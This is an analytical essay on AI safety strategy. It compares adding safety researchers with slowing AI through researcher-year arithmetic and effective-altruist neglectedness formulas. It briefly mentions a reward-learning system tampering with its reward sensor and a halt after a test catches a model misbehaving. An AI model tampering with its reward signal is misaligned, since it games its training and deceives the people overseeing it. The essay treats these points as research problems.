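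The small size of the safety field gives the argument some force. A capabilities researcher who left in 2011 had thousands of colleagues who could carry on the work, but if a donor chose not to hire a safety researcher, usually nobody else would have hired one instead. Replaceability therefore lowers the value of removing a capabilities researcher but does little to lower the value of adding a safety researcher.

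Yudkowsky's card-dealing image also applies only to persuading people one at a time. A law that binds every laboratory binds the next person in line too, and a treaty that covers all the leading countries does the same on a larger scale. Yudkowsky doubted that such measures were feasible, but for other reasons.

Another option was to persuade researchers to change direction, which might be much easier than getting them to quit. *Publish AI Research Guidelines*, a short LessWrong proposal, suggested that the Singularity Institute could tell researchers which lines of work would help make AI friendly and which would mostly help someone build an unfriendly one. The institute would first have had to understand every major area of AI well enough to judge it, and to decide whether naming the most dangerous lines of research would only draw attention to them.

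Warnings could also backfire. A commenter on Muehlhauser's guide worried that AI researchers, told that AGI would be very powerful and very dangerous, would believe the first, flattering claim and dismiss the second. If half of them took the warning seriously and the rest just worked harder, persuasion might not help.

### Muehlhauser's five steps

MIRI published the fullest statement of the case for research in 2013, in which Muehlhauser sketched the argument and gave Beckstead's compact version in a footnote. The argument has five steps: the future matters most; machine intelligence will shape it more than anything else; projects to improve how machine intelligence unfolds therefore deserve priority; Friendly AI research is the most promising of these projects; and people should therefore do it.

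Beckstead had defended the claim about the future in his dissertation, and Muehlhauser expected Bostrom's forthcoming book to make much of the case for the claim about machine intelligence. Muehlhauser was least confident in the claim that Friendly AI research is the most promising project, which had also received the least attention.

Only that claim makes the argument favour research over slowing AI. Without it, the argument supports any project that improves the outcome, and a treaty that gave safety researchers ten more years would qualify as easily as a research grant.

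The claim is also about research as a whole. Even if research was the most promising route overall, the next dollar could have done more good elsewhere, for instance if the field had money but couldn't find suitable people. The 2011 progress report on the institute's delayed papers suggests this was a real possibility.

Muehlhauser presented all this as a sketch to start a discussion. He was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should try to build a Friendly AI itself, and argued that humanity in general should do the research. His main worry was that the world's elites wouldn't find it fashionable to take the problem seriously until AGI was only a few decades away, when it would be especially hard to develop the mathematics in time. This is a reason to start research early. It also suggests that he wouldn't have expected governments to slow AI any time soon, though he didn't say so in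 the post.

### Bostrom on where effort counts

In the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave more general advice about what to work on, summarised in an online reading group's notes, *Superintelligence 29*. He treated a discovery as a way of making information arrive earlier than it otherwise would. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy, an earlier answer makes little difference, and later people or machines will probably be better at finding it. But an answer about AI safety may be useless if it arrives after the first superintelligence, so he advised working on problems that are time-sensitive in this way.

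He added two more tests. The work should be robustly positive, meaning good in many scenarios and on many moral views, and elastic to effort, meaning that a little more work produces a lot more result. Elasticity is the closest any of these texts comes to the economic idea of marginal return, and a field with about six full-time researchers was a natural place to look for it.

Slowing AI does reasonably well on time-sensitivity, since a delay is only useful before AGI arrives. It is less clearly robust, because a slowdown that only careful projects observe could leave a reckless one in the lead. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter implies a low score on elasticity, since one more campaigner would hardly affect a worldwide political process. But nobody had tested that, and someone who thought the first few campaigners would be unusually effective could have used Bostrom's tests to reach the opposite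 answer.

Bostrom named two aims as meeting his tests, strategic analysis (working out what would help) and building the field's capacity. He didn't conclude that technical research should come first.

### The strong claim and its opponents

The idea that one safety researcher outweighs any feasible slowdown is therefore a later summary that combines several narrower arguments. Yudkowsky came closest to this wording when he remarked that persuasion buys little time, but he was comparing academic persuasion with his own plan to assemble a Friendly AI team. His 2008 sentence about majoritarian strategies covers slowing in general, but it concerns how difficult slowing is, not how much good it would do. He clearly valued extra time, since he argued in 2013 that even a slowdown in economic growth might improve the odds of Friendly AI.

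Doubts about the feasibility of slowing AI persisted in later writing. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published in 2022, lists reasons people gave for not trying. One is that it is "practically impossible to convince AI professors" of the danger, and that a slowdown would need a massive number of people to agree. This is essentially Yudkowsky's old objection. Both are claims about what people can be persuaded to do, so new evidence about politics could overturn them even if the number of safety researchers stayed the same.

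Some LessWrong users made the opposite comparison. One argued that work on Friendly AI might do more harm than good by bringing AGI closer and leaving less time for everything else. Another argued that preventing an intelligence explosion requires only persuading everyone else, while building a Friendly AI requires that as well as solving a philosophical and mathematical problem with no margin for error and making sure the safe system comes first. This commenter guessed that a ban would be harder than ending the use of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and perhaps as hard as stopping global warming.

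The global warming end of that range looks more realistic. Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals at modest cost, while a company or country that gave up advanced AI would have had no substitute for it. Still, the commenter was right that a plan to build a Friendly AI first also has a political problem, which people arguing for research often left out.

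## How does the comparison between one researcher and a slowdown work?

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser never wrote out the calculation that the neglectedness argument relies on, so the version here is a reconstruction. In it, S is the number of safety researchers, C the number of capabilities researchers, and T the number of years until AGI. The calculation measures everything in researcher-years of safety work finished before AGI, where a researcher-year is one person's full-time research for a year.

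### One person joins, or one person leaves

Without a new researcher or a slowdown, the safety field does S × T researcher-years of work before AGI, where S is the number of safety researchers and T is the number of years until AGI. Someone who joins now and stays until AGI adds T researcher-years.

The effect of someone leaving capabilities research takes one more step. Suppose that AGI needs a fixed amount of capabilities work, and that progress is proportional to the number of people doing it. The amount needed is then C × T researcher-years. With one person fewer, the same work takes C × T / (C − 1) years, and for a large field that is almost exactly T/C years longer. All S safety researchers can keep working during the delay, so the departure gives the safety field S × T/C researcher-years. Dividing the gain from joining by the gain from leaving gives:

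T ÷ (S × T/C) = C/S

For the early 2010s, 10 safety researchers, 10,000 capabilities researchers and 20 years to AGI are reasonable round numbers. One more person joining safety research adds 20 researcher-years of work. If that person instead left capabilities research, AGI would be delayed by 20/10,000 of a year, or about 18 hours. The ten safety researchers would do 0.02 researcher-years of work in that time, about a week of one person's time, so joining safety research adds 1,000 times as much safety work as leaving capabilities research.

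T cancels out of the ratio, so someone who expects AGI in five years and someone who expects it in fifty should agree about the one-for-one choice. The ratio also doesn't depend on how fast returns to safety research diminish, because both options add to the same total of researcher-years. Even if returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the odds of success, that affects both options equally.

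### The break-even delay

A slowdown of the whole field that lasts D years gives the safety field S × D researcher-years. It matches one extra researcher when S × D equals T, so the break-even delay is:

D = T/S

With the early numbers, that is two years. For departures alone to delay AGI that long, about 900 of the 10,000 capabilities researchers would have had to leave for good. To match that delay in expectation, someone considering a career in advocacy would have needed, for example, a 10% chance of personally causing a 20-year delay. Hardly anyone could have believed they had such a chance, so on these numbers research is also the better choice in the whole-field comparison.

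The two options are closer when compared by money spent. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* guessed that $10 million of papers would persuade 30% of AI researchers. If all of them had then quit, AGI would have taken about 28.6 years instead of 20, and ten safety researchers would have gained 86 researcher-years. At the post's price of $100,000 a year, the same $10 million would have bought 100 researcher-years directly. The results are nearly equal, but only if everyone persuaded had quit, and Yudkowsky thought it was much harder to get researchers to quit than to make them concerned.

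### The same sums today

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there were 1,100 safety researchers in 2025, and the forum post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* gives a guess of 100,000 capabilities researchers. The present-day comparison uses these figures and assumes, purely for illustration, that AGI is three years away.

| | Early 2010s | Present day |
|---|---|---|
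| Safety researchers (S) | 10 | 1,100 |
| Capabilities researchers (C) | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Years until AGI (T) | 20 | 3 |
| One more safety researcher gives | 20 researcher-years | 3 researcher-years |
| One departure delays AGI by | 18 hours | 16 minutes |
| That delay gives | 0.02 researcher-years | 0.033 researcher-years |
| Joining compared with leaving (C/S) | 1,000 to 1 | 91 to 1 |
| Break-even delay (T/S) | 2 years | 1 day |

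The one-for-one version of the claim still holds because it depends on the relative size of the two fields, and both grew. Safety research grew 110-fold and capabilities research tenfold, so the ratio of capabilities to safety research fell by a factor of 11, from very large to fairly large. It would reach 1 only if the safety field became as big as the capabilities field.

Growth in the safety field cuts the break-even delay 110-fold, and the shorter wait for AGI cuts it by a further factor of almost seven. Growth in the capabilities field doesn't offset these reductions, because the break-even delay doesn't depend on that field's size. A slowdown that would have been worth far less than one researcher in 2012 can now be worth many researchers.

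With these numbers, each day of delay is worth about one extra safety researcher working until AGI. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.) In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks the model behind the estimate understates the delay a little. At that rate, a delay of two to three days is worth about two or three extra researchers.

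Anthropic's chief executive has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones, to slow the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Lifland's median estimate is that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a delay of about four months for superintelligence, but they use the same forecasting group's model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. The delay can be longer than the wait because the wait applies to one new model after another.

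Gould and Bostock consider 126 days disappointing, since the aim was to gain a year or two, but it is still worth about 126 researchers. An advocate who worked only on the waiting period for three years would match one safety researcher by raising the chance that it happens by 0.8 percentage points.

These figures may overstate the benefit of slowing. Lifland assumes that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and he describes his medians as very uncertain. The 1,100 also includes about 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy, who don't do technical research with the time they gain. Counting only the 600 technical researchers raises the break-even to about 1.8 days. Neither correction brings the break-even close to the two years of the early 2010s.

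The arithmetic relies on five assumptions, all false to some degree: that progress is proportional to headcount, that nobody replaces the researcher who leaves, that all researchers are equally good, that a researcher-year is worth the same whenever it happens, and that safety work does not advance capabilities.

### Computing power

Sinick and his co-author named researcher-years, adjusted for quality, as only one of the inputs that matter for AI progress, alongside money, computing power, and theory borrowed from other fields such as statistics.

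If losing 1% of its researchers slows the capabilities field by only half a percent, because progress also depends on computing power, then one researcher leaving today delays AGI by 8 minutes instead of 16. If an extra safety researcher is still worth as much as before, the ratio doubles to about 180 to 1, which strengthens the case for joining the safety field. But much safety research consists of experiments on large models, which also need computing power. If safety research depends on computing power to the same extent, the extra researcher is also worth half as much, and the ratio returns to 91 to 1.

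In general, the ratio becomes (b/a) × C/S, where a and b measure how strongly progress in capabilities and in safety respond to extra people. This is far from C/S only if a and b differ a lot. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes one scenario with such a difference, in which AI systems speed up safety research in 2030 while capabilities progress still depends mostly on massive increases in computing power. In that scenario, a capabilities researcher who quits barely slows capabilities progress.

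The whole-field comparison shifts the other way. If extra people matter only half as much to safety research, a slowdown has to make up for only half as much lost work, and the break-even drops to half a day. Dependence on computing power also gives governments something to restrict other than people, and counting chips is probably easier than persuading researchers. Lifland sees more promise than Amodei does in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research.

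### Replacement

If an employer replaces a fraction r of the work lost when someone leaves, the delay shrinks to (1 − r) × T/C, which quantifies Yudkowsky's point about the next researcher in line. If the employer replaces 90% of the work, the early ratio rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and the present one from 91 to about 910.

The same correction applies to safety jobs. Someone who takes a post that a nearly equal candidate would otherwise have filled adds much less than T. If q is the fraction of the work that the other candidate would have done, the ratio becomes:

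(1 − q)/(1 − r) × C/S

In 2012 q was probably close to zero for most safety posts, because the field couldn't find people. It is higher in a field with over a thousand jobs. But even if nobody replaced a departing capabilities researcher, q would have to reach about 99% for leaving capabilities research to do as much good as joining safety research. If capabilities researchers are replaced too, leaving is even less likely to do as much good.

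This correction applies to the hire but not to the slowdown, because a slowdown of the whole field also restricts any replacements. If a new safety researcher adds only half of what the headcount suggests, the break-even delay is also half as long.

### Unequal researchers

In a forum post urging more safety researchers to work on "buying time", Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez thought it plausible that the best researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median. They argued that a median researcher who delays AGI gives the best ones more time to work, and that this is worth far more than the median researcher's own safety research.

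To include their claim in the calculation, suppose that 11 of the 1,100 safety researchers are each worth 100 ordinary ones. The field then does the work of about 2,200 ordinary researchers, and the break-even delay falls from a day to half a day for an ordinary researcher but rises to 50 days for one of the top 11. The argument can therefore be bad advice for some researchers even if it is sound for others.

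Larsen and colleagues reached roughly that conclusion. They wanted 40–60% of safety researchers to work on buying time, up from what they estimated was about 20%, while those with a real chance of being among the best continued their research. They thought people could often tell which group they were in after trying research for 6 to 12 months. That seems optimistic for a field with little clear feedback, where some good ideas take years to validate. They also conceded that a small group of people might be unusually good at buying time. If so, the median researcher may be no better at delaying AGI than at safety research.

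The one-for-one claim is weaker here because capabilities researchers also differ in how much they contribute. With a present-day ratio of 91, the departure of a researcher who does the work of 91 average ones would matter as much as the addition of one safety researcher. The 100,000 probably includes many people whose work barely affects the most advanced systems, so a few people at the leading companies may well do that much. In the 2011 thread, a commenter argued that engineers were the wrong people to persuade because managers and directors decide what a company builds. A director who cancels a project removes its whole staff from the count.

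Anthropic's reorganisation gives a rough test. As part of the same announcement, Rojas reports, the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams to work that includes alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. If 100 people made that move for three years, the safety field would gain 300 researcher-years from their arrival. If they were average members of a field of 100,000, their absence would delay AGI by about 26 hours, worth 3.3 researcher-years. But they come from the teams that push the frontier. Suppose that only 3,000 people worldwide really determine the pace, and that they are among them. The delay is then over five weeks and gives the safety field about 110 researcher-years. Arrival still counts for more than departure, but by less than three to one. (The calculation ignores replacement,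 which a company short of senior staff may not manage quickly.)

But narrowing only one side is unfair. If only 3,000 capabilities researchers matter, perhaps only 30 safety researchers do. The ratio is then 100 to 1, close to where it started, but the break-even delay rises from a day to about five weeks. Counting more strictly changes the one-for-one ratio little, as long as you are equally strict with both fields, but it raises the break-even delay, which depends only on the size of the safety field.

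### Early years and late years

The calculation so far treats a researcher-year as worth the same in 2012 as in the last year before AGI. Larsen and colleagues argued that the last year is worth much more. By then the field is at its largest, and researchers know the most and can see what kind of system companies will build. They may also have AI assistants, which Larsen and colleagues guessed could make a year of safety research 5 to 10 times as valuable.

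If the final year counts 5 or 10 times as much as an ordinary year, the break-even delay falls by less than a factor of 5 or 10, because the extra safety researcher works through that year too. If the last of three years counts fivefold, the researcher contributes 2 + 5 = 7 ordinary researcher-years, while a year's delay at the end adds 5 × 1,100 = 5,500. The break-even delay is therefore 7/5,500 of a year, or about 11 hours. It is a little under 10 hours if the last year counts tenfold, and it stays above about 8 hours however valuable that year becomes. Giving the final year more weight reduces the break-even by a larger factor when AGI is further away. In the early example, a fivefold final year cuts it from two years to about six months.

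The safety field's growth matters more than this, and ignoring it is a weakness in the early argument. The two-year break-even assumed that there would still be ten safety researchers when AGI arrived. But a delay adds time at the end, when the whole field can use it. If a donor in the early 2010s had known that the field would have 1,100 people by the time AGI arrived, they would have put the break-even at 20/1,100 of a year, or about a week.

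That probably overstates how valuable slowing was in 2012, for two reasons. Part of the safety field's growth came from AI progress, because impressive systems persuaded people to worry, so slower AI would have meant slower recruitment. Early researchers also helped to create the later field, so each was worth more than their own 20 years of work. But anyone who expected the field to grow had much less reason to dismiss a slowdown than someone who looked only at the headcounts of the time. The one-for-one comparison still holds easily after the same correction, because it depends on the ratio of the two fields at the end, which is still 91 to 1.

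Some delays help safety research more than others. Larsen and colleagues distinguished a halt close to AGI, for example after a test catches a model misbehaving, from a general slowing of AI through fewer publications or fewer researchers. General slowing still gives safety research more people, better understanding and more time for work that has to be done in sequence. They thought a halt close to AGI would also let researchers use AI assistants and know the final design. Most early proposals for slowing AI called for general slowing.

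Even a delay near the end can come too early to be worth that much. In another scenario from *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, AI systems become far more capable within a single year, but safety research depends on new concepts and gets no large speed-up until 2032. A pause that ended in 2031 would add only ordinary human research time, and it would have to last past 2032 to add research time at the faster rate.

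### When safety work speeds up AI

Safety researchers sometimes worry that their own work brings AGI closer. The same ratio shows when they should. Suppose that each year a safety researcher does a full year of safety work and, as a side effect, contributes x researcher-years of capabilities work. Over T years the spillover brings AGI forward by x × T/C years, and that costs the safety field S × x × T/C researcher-years. What remains is:

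net gain = T × (1 − x × S/C)

The net gain falls to zero when x equals C/S, so a safety researcher today would have to do 91 years' worth of capabilities work for every year of safety work before doing no research became the better choice. In the early 2010s, the figure was 1,000 years. If someone's safety research helps capabilities as much as an average capabilities researcher's whole job does (x = 1), they lose about 1% of their value, or 12 days of work out of three years.

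*FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, by Gooen and Shovelain, works out limits of this kind using two quantities, a friendliness ratio and a leakage ratio. Together they limit how much knowledge useful for building AGI a project can produce per unit of safety knowledge and still do more good than harm.

The worry is therefore mostly misplaced for an average person, but it is serious for someone whose work might yield a general method for making AI systems better. Human-feedback training is a plausible example. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it made language models far easier to turn into products. If one idea brings AGI forward by a month, a field of 1,100 people loses about 92 researcher-years, slightly more than the 90 that 30 researchers would contribute in three years.

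The worry was also more serious when very few people were trying to build AGI. By the strictest 2014 count, seven people were aiming at AGI and six were working on its safety, so the harm would outweigh the good if x was even a little above 1. Safety advocates talked about AGI when most AI researchers thought the idea was silly, and some of the people they convinced went on to build it. That effect doesn't show up in a ratio based on every AI researcher in the world.

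Founding an AI company in the name of safety is the hardest case to judge. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that leading the field "also accelerates the field". If a company employs ten average capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, the spillover cancels only 11% of the safety work at today's ratio. But if each of the ten does the work of ten average researchers, x is 100, and the company does slightly more harm than good. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices, so most of the benefit comes from what other companies do. Counting researcher-years leaves out this benefit, so a company that makes this defence needs evidence that its rivals have changed their practices.

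## How did effective altruists turn neglectedness into a formula?

Counting researcher-years shows how much safety work a new researcher or a slowdown would add, but not how much good that work would do. Effective altruists tried to estimate the good with a formula that multiplies a problem's size by how easy it is to make progress on it, then divides by the effort already going into it. On the usual assumptions, one more person in a field of 10 does 100 times as much good as one more person in a field of 1,000. This way of thinking helped persuade Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours to make AI a priority, but neither used it to compare safety research with slowing AI.

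### From a funder's checklist to three factors

GiveWell began looking for a method in 2012. It believed that most big foundations chose their causes "from the heart" and only then became careful, although the choice of cause probably explained most of the variation in how much good they did. Its own first list of criteria had four items:

- a large gap between the world as it is and the world as it could be
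- few people who could get the change by paying for it or voting for it
- few other strong funders
- good results from the strong funders already there

A strong funder with good results therefore counted both against a cause and in its favour.

By May 2013 the criteria were simpler. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) explained that GiveWell Labs, which became Open Philanthropy, was looking for causes with unusually little philanthropic funding for their importance and tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort can produce. Staff spent about 20 hours on a first look at a cause, asking what the problem was, what anyone could do about it, and who else was working on it.

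A cause could do badly on one criterion and still rate well overall. In 2014, Coefficient Giving's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* tentatively concluded that high importance and little crowding outweighed low tractability for global catastrophic risks as a group. It also warned that a philanthropist would probably struggle to know whether they were reducing such risks.

80,000 Hours calls its factors scale, neglectedness and solvability. Solvability began as a qualitative score. In February 2017, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* described a rewrite that redefined it as the percentage of a problem you would expect to solve by doubling the resources that go into it. With that definition, multiplying the three factors gives a marginal return.

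### The formula

*Against neglectedness*, a critique of the framework, gives the definitions as rates:

scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved

solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources

neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

When you multiply the three, both percentages cancel, and what remains is the good done per extra person or dollar.

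Suppose a disease kills 50,000 people a year, 200 people work on it, and doubling their number would solve 4% of the problem. Each percentage point solved saves 500 lives a year, so scale is 500. Doubling the workforce is a 100% increase, so solvability is 4 ÷ 100, or 0.04. One more person increases a workforce of 200 by 0.5%, so neglectedness is 0.5. The product is 500 × 0.04 × 0.5, or 10 lives a year for each extra person. If 2,000 people already worked on the disease and the other two factors stayed the same, the product would be one life a year.

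But the other two factors needn't stay the same. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that the formula is true whatever the returns to effort are, so they can't be inferred from it. The substantive assumption is that solvability stays constant as a field grows, meaning that each doubling of effort solves as much of the problem as the one before. Total progress then rises with the logarithm of effort, and the value of adding one more person is proportional to 1/x, where x is the number already working on the problem.

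The usual reason to expect something like this is that people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours adds that you can do more good, by your own standards, by working on things you value more than most people do. It thinks society greatly undervalues future generations, so good ways of helping them are still available. Work on an unexplored problem also produces information, because the problem could turn out to be easier than anyone thought. Feng gives a separate justification based on counterfactual impact, which is that other people are unlikely to duplicate your work if the problem is unlikely to attract them later.

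Other funders' spending can be far out of proportion to the size of the problems. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* compares cancer with tuberculosis. Cancer kills about eight times as many people but gets about 100 times as much research funding, or more than 12 times as much per death. This gap makes a tuberculosis grant look promising, but it doesn't show that the next dollar for tuberculosis does 12 times as much good.

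### When nobody knows how hard a problem is

Owen Cotton-Barratt made the best argument for the 1/x rule in 2014, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute. He considered problems that need solving only once and whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to the nearest power of ten. His examples included economical fusion power and a concrete description of human values.

In his model, a problem has a difficulty D. Spending D units of effort solves it completely, and spending less achieves nothing. Nobody knows D in advance. As a rough test of ignorance, he suggested that there should be no tenfold range, such as 100 to 1,000, in which you are more than 30% confident that D lies. Someone that uncertain should spread their belief fairly evenly over the powers of ten. If L is the lowest plausible difficulty, H the highest, and z the effort spent, then:

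chance of success by z = ln(z/L) ÷ ln(H/L)

chance of success from the next unit = 1 ÷ (z × ln(H/L))

Suppose a problem might take anything from one researcher-year to a million, and each of the six tenfold steps in that range is equally likely to contain the answer. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 then adds the same one-in-six chance of solving the problem as going from 1,000 to 10,000, but takes 90 researcher-years instead of 9,000. The next researcher-year has a 0.72% chance of solving the problem if 10 have already been done, and a 0.0072% chance if 1,000 have.

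These are the chances before anyone starts. If people have already spent z units without success, they have learned that D is larger than z, and the chance that the next unit succeeds rises to 1 ÷ (z × ln(H/z)). In the example, it becomes 0.87% after 10 researcher-years and 0.014% after 1,000, a ratio of about 60 instead of 100.

Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models a harder case, in which someone tries one approach after another and can't tell whether a failure reflects a bad idea or a hard problem. AI safety researchers are often in that position. Cotton-Barratt's update also requires them to recognise a solution when they find one, and many couldn't be sure of doing so.

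Cotton-Barratt's z is all the effort so far, while neglectedness usually means the people or money at work now. He connected the two in a follow-up that December, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. If funding grows at a steady rate, total past spending is proportional to current annual spending, R. An extra dollar brings the eventual solution forward slightly, by 1/R of a year if annual spending is still R when the solution comes. Allowing for growth gives his rule for quick estimates:

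value of an extra dollar ≈ B × p ÷ (R × ln(H/z))

B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, and p is the chance that the problem is solved before total spending reaches H. For fusion he guessed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world had spent 100 times as much as it had so far. That comes to about $22 of benefit per dollar.

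In this rule, B corresponds to scale, 1/R to neglectedness, and the rest to tractability. Cotton-Barratt hadn't set out to reproduce the three-factor framework, and he took the match as some evidence that the framework was robust. The evidence is fairly weak, because the 1/R comes almost directly from assigning equal probability to each power of ten, and anyone who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept the result.

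He also concluded that tractability probably matters less than scale or neglectedness. If H is 100 times the effort so far, ln(H/z) is 4.6, and if H is a million times the effort so far, it is 13.8. A 10,000-fold disagreement about difficulty therefore changes the answer only threefold. The exceptions are problems that are probably impossible, such as building a perpetual motion machine, and problems that nobody could solve soon, such as sending people to other stars. For other problems, the number of people already working on them can matter more than a technical judgement about whether the work will succeed, which makes the comparison easier for people without the expertise to make that judgement.

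### Fields with many problems

AI safety is a collection of problems, and solving some of them may help without solving the rest. Cotton-Barratt argued that such fields also have roughly logarithmic returns if their problems range in difficulty over several powers of ten, hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones on average, and no single discovery is far more valuable than the others. Each power of ten then contains about the same number of problems, so each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same benefit.

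He tested this on a made-up field with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, where researchers divide their effort equally among all the unsolved ones. After 1,000 units of effort, the marginal return was about a quarter of what it had been after 200, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, it fell by a factor of only 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

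He therefore expected the rule to be least reliable near the beginning and end of a field. The companion post, *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), found support for the rule in data on drug approvals, quality of life, the history of research, and how industrial costs fall with experience. These data come from large, mature areas, so they are poor evidence about a field of ten people.

### A field of 10 and a field of 1,000

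How much less the next person is worth in the larger field depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* quotes Open Philanthropy as saying that it tends to think of returns to grantmaking "as logarithmic by default". But in 2021 Open Philanthropy modelled GiveWell's returns with a gentler curve, on which marginal value is inversely proportional to effort raised to the power 0.375. On that curve, the next person's value would fall less as the field grew, though applying it to a research field is a stretch.

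| Assumption about returns | Value of the next unit of effort at 10, compared with 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 times as much |
| Logarithmic, allowing for failure so far (the example above) | 60 times as much |
| Constant up to 100, then logarithmic | 10 times as much |
| The gentler curve for GiveWell | 5.6 times as much |

An argument that relied on a hundredfold advantage in 2012 could be wrong by a factor of ten or more even if the headcount was correct.

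With logarithmic returns, the improvement in the odds of success depends on the percentage by which total effort grows. If AGI is 20 years away, one more researcher adds 10% to the total in a field of 10 but only 0.1% in a field of 1,000. Slowing AI by one year adds 5% in both, so it improves the odds by the same amount however large the field is.

### How AI scored

In 2016, Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why Open Philanthropy would make AI a major priority. He rated its importance as extremely high, its neglectedness as high, and its tractability as reasonable.

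The importance came mostly from what he called transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more. He couldn't think of any other development that was as likely to be as transformative and had such a large difference between its best and worst outcomes.

On neglectedness, Karnofsky saw a large AI field with few people working mainly on AI's risks. Elon Musk had paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's grant programme but was now concentrating on OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale. He worried, though, that well-funded AI labs might end up covering everything useful themselves, making Open Philanthropy's grants unnecessary.

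Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, because he thought any technical work done now would probably be irrelevant by the time transformative AI arrived. He changed his mind partly because it might arrive soon and partly because he had learned from talking with researchers about problems they could already study. One was how to prevent a system that learns from rewards from tampering with the sensor that reports them.

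80,000 Hours published its first AI profile around the same time. The announcement, *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), called the work "mostly neglected", with funding "well under $10 million a year". Robert Wiblin scored the problem on the organisation's numerical scale, on which two extra points mean a tenfold difference.

| Factor | Score | Meaning |
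|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 out of 16 | A 1–10% risk of a serious catastrophe within 100 years |
| Neglectedness | 8 out of 12 | $10 million of funding a year |
| Solvability | 4 out of 8 | Doubling the effort would cut the risk by about 1% of its size |

Because the scale is logarithmic, you add the scores instead of multiplying, which gives 27. If a scale score of 15 means a risk of about 3.2%, the midpoint between 1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale, then doubling the effort removes 1% of that risk, or about 0.03 percentage points, and costs another $10 million a year. The 2011 workshop estimate on LessWrong was that $10 million would remove three percentage points, about 100 times as much. Both estimates came from people who thought AI risk deserved far more money.

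80,000 Hours advises against relying on absolute figures like these. It treats a four-point gap, which represents a hundredfold difference, as reasonable evidence that one problem is more effective to work on than another, and a gap of three or less as closer to a toss-up. Its scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, which it doesn't believe.

Its later AI articles had a similar message. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd says that looking for big, solvable and neglected problems led the organisation to AI risk long before ChatGPT. In August 2022 Benjamin Hilton wrote its longest and most detailed problem profile, on existential risks from AI. *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) introduces the subject through past breakthroughs such as the plough and the steam engine.

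Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, now gives significantly more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability than it originally did, and is willing to fund causes that aren't neglected if they matter enough.

### The option nobody scored

Karnofsky, in his 2016 case, and Wiblin, in his scorecard, both rate AI risk as a single problem, so neither scores slowing AI separately. The work Wiblin recommends is technical research, strategic research on how governments should handle intelligent machines, and indirect help such as publicising the problem.

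Karnofsky did consider slowing AI, but his impression was that regulating it in 2016 would probably be "unhelpful or even counterproductive". For instance, regulation might slow down systems that posed few risks and did significant good, or drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that people funded to think about misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract attention, which would make premature regulation more likely. If an activity does harm, its neglect is no reason to fund it. But he was objecting to slowing the AI of 2016, and he explicitly left open when regulation might become advisable.

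Someone who thought slowing AI would help could have used the same scoring. 80,000 Hours assumes that any problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise, so campaigning for a slowdown would have scored 10 for neglectedness. That is two points more than AI risk as a whole, which is a tenfold advantage under the formula. With the same score for scale, campaigning would have needed a solvability score of only 2 to match the total of 27. To earn that score, another $1 million of campaigning would have had to remove a thousandth of the risk from AI, and whether it could have done so is debatable.

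Cotton-Barratt's argument doesn't favour research either, since he gave political lobbying as another example of a problem of unknown difficulty. The early preference for research must therefore rest on a judgement about politics, such as Yudkowsky's view that one campaigner achieves almost nothing without a mass movement. Such judgements can be wrong. Coefficient Giving says its early grants to the movement to build more housing looked hard to justify on tractability, and that the movement has since won major reforms in New York and California. One success chosen by the funder is weak evidence about campaigns in general, and housing reform doesn't need the agreement of rival countries.

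### Neglected for a good reason

A neglected problem may be too hard. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health. Yet only a tiny number of institutes work on preventing its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard.

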